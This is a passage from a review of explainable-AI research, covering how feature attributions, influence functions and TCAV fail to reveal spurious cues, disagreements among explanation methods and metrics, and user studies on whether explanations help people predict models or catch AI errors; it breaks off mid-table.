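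Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and healthy networks on ordinary images, to imitate a user who has no images with the cue. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. The scores are less clear-cut, because three of the four methods had similarities between 0.35 and 0.39 on the tag task, which counts as weak, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has no healthy network to compare with, and an odd-looking map of a hand doesn't suggest that a hospital tag is the cause.

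They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly the prediction of a class depends on a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", that the user defines with sample pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but not the blur. When nobody tested for the cue, the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal the fault. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, ranked more images with the cue near the top if the user started from an image that had it. In the faulty networks, more of the top-ranked images belonged to the correct class, which could give a user false confidence.

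Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether a dog-breed network was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned that there might be misleading cues. Among those who weren't, the median rating for faulty networks was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influence functions also gave healthy networks a 3. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty networks, with a median of 2.

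These results are compatible with well-known successes in which people could see the cue. When LIME showed that a classifier relied on snow to recognise wolves, the snow was in the pictures, and people could see that it didn't belong in the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm reliance on a visible cue if the user already suspects it, chooses an image that contains it and asks about the class associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this problem and argues that some may be effective even for unknown cues.

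### Explanations that change too easily

An explanation is hard to rely on if an invisible change to the input produces a different one. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that small changes to an input can alter both feature attributions and influence scores, and calculated that the problem grows with the number of inputs. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and tiny changes to all of them can add up. (Someone can also exploit this on purpose.)

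An explanation can be unstable because the model's behavior changes sharply near an input, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. Fokkema and colleagues proved that useful advice must sometimes change sharply as well. A useless explanation can also be stable, as with a blank map that is the same for every input.

LIME and many versions of SHAP test a random sample of variations, so a second run on the same input may produce different scores. More computation usually solves this. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the sample until the explanations stopped changing much, which took 3,000 variations for LIME on tables of data. For a model with seven features, they could calculate SHAP values exactly because there are only 128 possible groups of features, compared with over a million for 20 features.

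*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence functions gave fairly accurate estimates for small networks but were often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on details of the training and on which test cases the researchers picked. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the reason for these failures unclear and examined how researchers validate the estimates. The usual check is to retrain the network without a case and see what changes. But a deep network's predictions also change when someone retrains it on the same data with a different random seed, so a reasonable estimate could fail the check. Whether the fault lies in the estimates or in the check, a bank with a large network would have little basis for telling an applicant which past loan most influenced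 a refusal.

### When methods disagree about one model

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanations. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal. Almost none worried about differences in the raw scores, because they knew LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

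Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top *k*:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" measures how many of the top features two explanation methods have in common. Stricter versions of the measure require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The paper compared six methods on models trained on COMPAS scores, German credit records, news articles and photographs. On COMPAS, the methods often agreed about the top five features, but there were only seven to choose from, so any two lists had to share at least three. Rankings of all seven features were less consistent, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple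 defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on individual pixels was 0.001.

Han and colleagues' result implies that explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. But a user who treats them all as answers to the same question, "what mattered?", has to choose between them when they disagree.

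In a follow-up study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared conflicting explanations of a neural network trained on COMPAS data. They picked SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, and about a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them, and only 2 suggested measuring something such as faithfulness.

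These samples are small, but choosing by intuition is a serious problem because it favors plausible explanations. If a network relies on something absurd, people will reject the accurate explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

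### When the tests disagree

In recent benchmarks, no method passed every test. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks, including the traditional convolutional network ResNet-50 and several transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The table shows the share of each map that fell inside the object's outline (a random map would score 0.18) and how much tiny changes to the image altered the map (lower is better).

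| Method | Inside outline: ResNet-50 | Inside outline: ViT-B/16 | Inside outline: EfficientViT-B2 | Instability: ResNet-50 | Instability: ViT-B/16 | Instability: EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 2.69 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 16.41 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 1.70 |

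Grad-CAM does well on ResNet-50 but loses the object on EfficientViT-B2, while VarGrad locates it there but is wildly unstable on ViT-B/16, where a few images may account for much of the average. Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods by whether a map's brightest point fell in a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35, so a good result on one network is weak evidence about another. (Neither measure of location tests faithfulness directly. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map should miss the wolf.)

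The tests included a direct measure, faithfulness correlation, which compares importance scores with the effects of deleting features. With the standard settings, every method scored close to zero on every network, and the differences between methods were no larger than chance would produce, so the metric couldn't rank them.

New methods often get the best scores on deletion and insertion tests, at least in the papers that introduce them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports the best scores for its own method, VTRACE, on models that reason about images and text. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) ranks its method, BiCAM, first overall on vision transformers, although a rival does slightly better on ImageNet photographs when the most important patches are removed first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces Ra-NEM, which came first of nine methods on three networks and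 fifth on another. Ra-NEM optimizes insertion and deletion scores, so its success on them is not very surprising. It also passed the weight-randomization test and was the most stable method, which is better evidence.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model and altered those features to measure their actual effects. SHAP's scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects (about 0.26) but not with their direction. For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in all conditions.

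Different metrics can also reverse the verdict on a single comparison. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), one of two methods wins on insertion, the other wins on overlap with the object, and deletion shows no clear difference. A small example shows how such conflicts arise. Suppose a model scores applications by their documents. It gives 0.8 for proof of identity, which can be a passport or a driving licence, and 0.2 for a payslip. An applicant supplies all three and scores 1. One explanation singles out the passport and another the payslip:

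| Explanation | Score with only this document | Score without this document |
|---|---|---|
| Passport | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Payslip | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Two metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rank the passport and the payslip differently even though both are working properly. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the chosen features are kept, and it is higher for the passport. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the score is lost when those features are removed, and it is higher for the payslip because the licence makes the passport unnecessary.

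Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two metrics and a third, infidelity, can each rank explanations in the opposite order from the others. They think this happens because "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete instruction. They write many of the existing metrics in one form:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega)\,]$$

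Designing a metric for an explanation *e* means choosing which altered inputs ω to try (ν), what counts as a good result for each (ℓ) and how to combine the results (𝒜). Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose should guide these choices. For example, an applicant who wants to know which documents are enough needs sufficiency, while an auditor who suspects that one document changed the decision needs comprehensiveness. The researchers tried this approach on a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons it gives to people it refuses. The setting justified some of the bank's choices but left others open.

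## Experiments on whether people can predict a model from its explanations

Faithfulness metrics don't involve readers, so a bank could choose its explanations with a well-justified metric and still leave the refused applicant with no better understanding. Researchers have to test people to find out whether they understand a model. The usual test is forward simulation, in which participants study some of a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predict its output for other cases.

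### Why predictions are better evidence than ratings

Unlike a prediction, a person's rating of an explanation can't turn out to be wrong, because it only reports their impression. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows that such ratings can mean little. In the study, 189 people practised choosing the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each attempt, one group saw a useful explanation, such as that people with long lifespans should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group saw an empty one, such as that claiming at 70 pays this person the most in the long run, and a third saw none.

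In a later test without help, the average error was 2.5 years for people who had seen useful explanations, 3.1 for those who had seen empty ones and 2.9 for those who had seen none. Yet satisfaction with the AI agent differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between people who saw useful explanations and those who saw empty ones. The participants were learning a task, not predicting an opaque model, but in both settings a satisfaction questionnaire can fail to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones.

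Forward simulation has weaknesses too. Someone who recognises dogs can predict the outputs of an accurate dog classifier without knowing anything about how it works. An explanation can also reveal the model's output, as LIME's does if it displays the prediction. And people may learn to predict a model just by seeing enough of its decisions, in which case the explanations aren't the reason they succeed.

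### Early experiments

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid these problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used one neural network that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and another that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and repeated their predictions without being able to look back at those cases. In a second test, they saw a case with its output and explanation, and predicted what the network would do after an edit to that case. The network was wrong in half of the cases, so participants who gave the true answer would predict its output correctly only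 half the time.

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 63% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, give or take 9. Explanations that showed a similar "prototype" case raised accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. These explanations were not post-hoc, because they came from a network built to classify by prototypes. No other result was clear, including those for all the methods combined. The study was small enough to miss improvements of several points. But Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

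One of their examples shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The network judged a review positive, and an anchor rule attributed this to the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the network's output for an edited review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words had changed. The rule didn't help because it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet". Across all the explanation methods, participants predicted this output correctly 7 times out of 13.

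People might do better if they could see the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first two, participants guessed the apartment prices a linear model would predict. Some saw the weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only the inputs and the output. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions made nearly the same predictions for the test apartments.

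Participants who could see a model with two weights guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who could see eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. The eight weights described the model completely and faithfully, so faithfulness alone did not make the model easier to predict. Seeing the weights also did not help people judge the model's advice. People who saw them were less likely than those who didn't to correct the model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which was far too high. That difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from it.

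Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these early studies on saliency maps and similar attributions, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios, and how much each method helped varied widely by scenario. A method's score on correctness metrics had no clear link to how well people predicted the model, and on some datasets people did worse with methods that scored higher. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the methods' maps also differed in appearance and complexity. People might predict a model better from a less correct map that is easy to read than from a correct but cluttered one.

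### Varying only the correctness

Baer and colleagues kept the explanations' appearance constant and changed only how correct they were. They generated wandering curves of 200 points and added either a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each. A simulated AI labelled curves with an added peak "Class A" and curves with an added valley "Class B". The curves had many other bumps of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot.

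A heatmap over each curve highlighted a region as important. For one group, the highlighted region matched the added peak or valley exactly. For the other participants, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. Participants still had to look at the curve underneath and work out that peaks and valleys mattered, because even a perfectly placed heatmap did not reveal the class. Each of the 200 participants made 20 practice predictions and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then made 20 test predictions with heatmaps but no feedback, and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

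| Overlap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Real methods could plausibly differ by as much as 85% and 100% do, and developers would like to know whether such differences matter.

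Accuracy was not meaningfully lower with 55% overlap than with 70%. Baer and colleagues think this suggests a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But people who saw heatmaps with 70% overlap were already within five percentage points of guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. An easier task might have shown a steady decline. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the badly placed ones were merely useless or led people away from patterns they might otherwise have found.

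Of the 51 people who saw perfectly placed heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many of the others scored close to chance. Nobody who saw heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. The experiment can't show why so many people failed with fully correct explanations, but 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, not the curve, and may have been confused about what the heatmap was for.

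These percentages can't be converted into scores for real explanation methods. An 85% overlap is not equivalent to 85% on a deletion test, and a real attribution can be wrong in ways other than being shifted sideways.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 answers correctly with perfectly placed heatmaps, only 12 named the right pattern, while 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Guessing can't account for their scores, since someone guessing would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. These people had learned something that let them predict the AI, but it is unclear what the 11 who didn't name the right pattern had learned.

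Participants may have learned the right pattern but been unable to put it into words. Most people can speak their first language correctly without being able to explain its grammar, and a bump in an unlabelled curve is hard to describe. The researchers also had to classify short answers, and two people working independently disagreed on 27 of the 200 before resolving their differences. If these difficulties are the whole explanation, the predictions are better evidence of understanding than the descriptions.

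Another possibility is that people learned to use the heatmaps without forming an accurate idea of how the AI worked. The heatmaps were on the screen during the test, but in real life a heatmap of this kind appears only after the model has processed the case, when its output is already available. Working out an answer from a heatmap is therefore different from predicting the model's next decision. Hase and Bansal took the explanations away before their forward test, which is closer to the situation of a loan applicant deciding whether to apply again.

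A wrong rule can also give right answers because the test cases are too similar. Suppose the lender whose customers all pay about a third of their income in rent uses the model based only on rent, and a loan officer believes that the model uses income. The officer would predict the model's ratings almost perfectly for the customers in the records, but would wrongly expect a loan for the applicant with a good income and a cheap room, whom the model refuses because the rent is low.

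If understanding is an ability, the officer has some, but only for familiar cases. That might be enough to estimate how many of next month's applicants will get loans, but not to tell someone what to change or to notice that the model will treat people with cheap rooms unfairly. A forward simulation test is therefore much more informative if it includes cases where the right rule and the wrong rules people are likely to infer give different predictions. Hase and Bansal's edited cases are a step in this direction, though they chose the edits at random rather than to distinguish particular rules.

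Some people also named the right pattern but predicted poorly. At 85% overlap, 9 of the 17 who named it got fewer than 16 predictions right. Some of them may have known that peaks and valleys mattered but picked the wrong bump because the heatmap was slightly out of place. All nine would have looked better if they had been asked only for the rule, so neither asking for the rule nor asking for predictions can replace the other.

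### The illusion of explanatory depth

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding were not a reliable guide to whether they could predict the AI. With perfectly placed heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict it. Self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), and mostly hardly at all otherwise. Even with fully correct explanations, the correlation appeared only among people who predicted well, although these subgroups were small. A user who doesn't know whether an explanation is correct therefore can't know whether their sense of understanding reflects how well they can predict the AI.

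Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and similarly found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy somewhere between a fall of 2.9 points and a rise of 5.2.

Psychologists found this kind of overconfidence long before anyone tested it with AI. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, and then to explain how these worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for causal explanations than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One suggested cause is that people who can name a system's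 main parts assume they know how the parts work together. A list of features with SHAP values names the parts of a model's decision, so it could easily produce the same illusion.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people using SHAP. Their model predicted from seven features whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded to show its SHAP value, and could load more requests or try out invented ones. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw how they had done. In one study, a moderator guided 40 people through these steps. In the other, 107 people did them alone online, after first seeing the predictions without explanations. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

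| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation led people with a moderator to rate their own understanding lower, as in the original experiments. It had little effect on people working alone, who spent less time on it. Answering the questions did not lower the ratings in either group. People working alone lost confidence only when they saw their results, and their final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanations.

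They had good reason to, since the average score was 2.85 out of 8 with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing. People had learned something, but far less than they thought. It is hard to tell how much of this came from SHAP rather than from the predictions, because Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone who had seen only the predictions. A disappointing score would also lower most people's ratings, whatever kind of explanation they had studied. The clearest effect of the SHAP values was to make people working alone feel they understood the model better.

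### Reading too much into explanations

People can also fully understand an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support, as the refused applicant did with debt's SHAP value. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how common such mistakes are in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, using models simple enough to guarantee that the explanations were faithful. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk. For each kind, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, only one of which could be judged from the explanation. For example, a chart of each feature's overall importance to a model doesn't show whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

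People did much better on the statements that the explanation could settle. With a chart showing how the prediction changed as two features varied, 85% judged these correctly, compared with 68% with feature importance, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with the model itself. On statements that the explanation could not settle, people given counterfactuals did best, but only 39% of them recognised that they could not tell. With feature importance and with the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell.

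Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The comparison with counterfactuals supports this, but the results for the model itself fit the conclusion less well. The model was about as hard to understand as the counterfactuals, yet people read too much into it more often.

In interviews by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026, *Explanation Navigator*), nine people with no training in machine learning studied explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original decision. Four used SHAP values to work out which way a feature should change. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values, so the applicant should increase them. By this reasoning, the refused applicant should borrow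 more, because their debt had a SHAP value of −8.75.

All nine also misread curves that showed how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed. They judged how much a feature had contributed to the current score by the shape of its curve, such as its steepness. Showing people all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes. Some people stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

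Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with either SHAP values or these curves. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only the explanations gave that answer 28.7% of the time for SHAP and 16.4% for the curves. Some may have assumed that a researcher would only ask questions that had answers, but real applicants also want answers to their questions.

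Other participants could first question a chatbot about the explanations for two sample applicants. If the chatbot only told them when an explanation couldn't answer their question, and why, they later recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions for SHAP and 34.3% for the curves. If it also showed them an explanation that could answer the question, these figures rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. They also did better on the questions that the explanations could answer, so they were not just choosing "cannot tell" more often. But they still drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They also took the test straight after using the chatbot, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

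## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

People who work with AI advice, such as loan officers, have to decide whether to follow it. They rarely have to predict what the model will output, because they can see the output. If explanations give people some understanding of the model, those explanations should help them tell good advice from bad. Researchers worry most about overreliance, which means accepting advice when it is wrong.

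### Agreement, accuracy and errors caught

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 70 of them. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 70) | 56 | 63 |
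| Wrong advice accepted (out of 30) | 15 | 18 |
| Errors caught (out of 30) | 15 | 12 |
| Answers that agree with the AI | 71 | 81 |
| Correct answers | 71 | 75 |

A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped. But people caught fewer errors, and they were no better at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is 30 points in both columns. They just accepted more of everything, which pays off if the AI is usually right. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and people become more likely to accept any piece of advice by an amount *a*, their accuracy changes by

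$$p\,a - (1-p)\,a = (2p-1)\,a$$

In this case the change is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The same explanations would change nothing if the AI were right half the time, and would lower people's scores by 4 points if it were right 30% of the time.

Even the 4-point gain may not be worth having. The explanations prevent seven rejections of good advice but lead people to miss three more errors. If missing an error does more than 7/3 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, people would be better off without the explanations.

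Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, and gave them advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and the odds of a correct answer by about 16%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

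Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs alone and the specifications alone. People who got these assessments along with explanations were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who got only the overall advice. They caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% versus 43.8%), but this drop is uncertain because each person saw only four errors. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have been right about 75% of the time.

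### When the AI is no better than the person

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate at tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting loan defaults. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people it was advising. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their accuracy, but using the AI's answers alone would be more accurate still.

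Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either could alone, which they call complementary performance. Their studies involved 1,626 people, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Everyone who got the AI's advice also saw how confident it was, and some saw explanations as well. The explanations for reviews were either words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers.

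On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw LIME's explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the advice and confidence score without one.

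These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations made people 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. Participants found out after each question whether they had been right, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

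The study was a turning point because it set a harder test, in which explanations had to improve on AI advice alone and the AI was no better than its users. However, the LSAT result is evidence more about persuasion than about explanations of models, because none of the explanations described how the AI had reached its answer. Bansal and colleagues found no automated method that could produce reasonable explanations for these questions, so they adapted some from a test-preparation book and wrote their own arguments for the wrong answers.

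### The average effect

Haag combined the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on classification tasks. To compare results across tasks, he expressed each one as a standardized gain, the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so a standardized gain of 0.5 would be about 6 percentage points.

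| Comparison | Standardized gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
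| – examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit comes from the advice. Adding explanations gives a further gain of 0.09, which would be about one percentage point in the used-car experiment. Even that may be too high, because the gain was largest in the studies with the most problems. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear assignment of people to groups or selective reporting. In the 17 studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was not significantly different from zero. When he removed only the four high-risk studies, the gain fell to 0.07 and narrowly missed significance.

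Feature attributions were the only type of explanation with a gain clearly above zero, but they may not work better than the others. The differences between types could easily be due to chance, and the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide. A counterfactual might help an applicant who wants to change a decision but not a loan officer who has to check it. Haag likewise suspects that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type.

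The meta-analysis measured accuracy and did not count how many errors people caught. A small average gain could therefore come from people accepting more advice, both right and wrong, as in the invented case. Haag also had to treat AI advice with and without a confidence score as the same baseline, although Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that advice with a confidence score is harder to improve on.

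### More confidence without more accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effects of the AI's advice and its explanation by showing them one at a time. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. At each stage they could change their answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

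| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate, but no more confident, after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Some of the extra confidence could have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since nobody took a third look without an explanation. In a second experiment on similar puzzles, people who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw the probability the AI gave to each answer corrected 37.5%. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant.

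Explanations can also draw people's attention away from what they need to check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people working with AI suggestions for nurses' shifts. When the suggestions came with explanations, people spent more time looking at the explanations and less at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations, but neither their confidence nor the number of suggestions they accepted changed significantly. The paper concludes that the explanations served as a "reassurance cue" rather than as evidence that people evaluated.

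In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people work with an AI that answered questions about short texts and was right half the time. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse. Highlights produced by Integrated Gradients got the lowest ratings, but the people who saw them had the highest average score, although the differences in performance between groups were not significant. Pafla and colleagues point out that distrust helps when an AI is wrong this often, so the correlation might disappear or reverse with a more accurate one. The dilemma they describe would remain, because a helpful explanation of a wrong answer makes the error more convincing.

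### Making answers cheaper to check

The best evidence for explanations comes from tasks where they make checking the AI's answer much easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer.

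In five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the error.

The highlighted routes made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but they reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in mazes of 50 by 50, which are very tedious to solve alone. Another group got the same information as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people tried this version. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze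 also reduced overreliance. People seem to accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort, and designers can make checking easier.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this explains most of the conflicting results, because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Of the 29 results reviewed, including the maze study, five involved explanations that allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence were enough to produce the gain without explanations. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

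Whether people can verify an answer depends on the task as well as the explanation. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a trusted biography, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence alone. Highlights help much less with judging whether a film review is positive when the review praises the special effects but ends in disappointment. If the AI wrongly calls the review positive and highlights the praise, the highlights may accurately show what drove its answer, but the reader would still have to read the whole review to find the mistake.

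Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, on LSAT questions, also fits this idea. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on 60% of the questions:

| | Right advice accepted | AI errors corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
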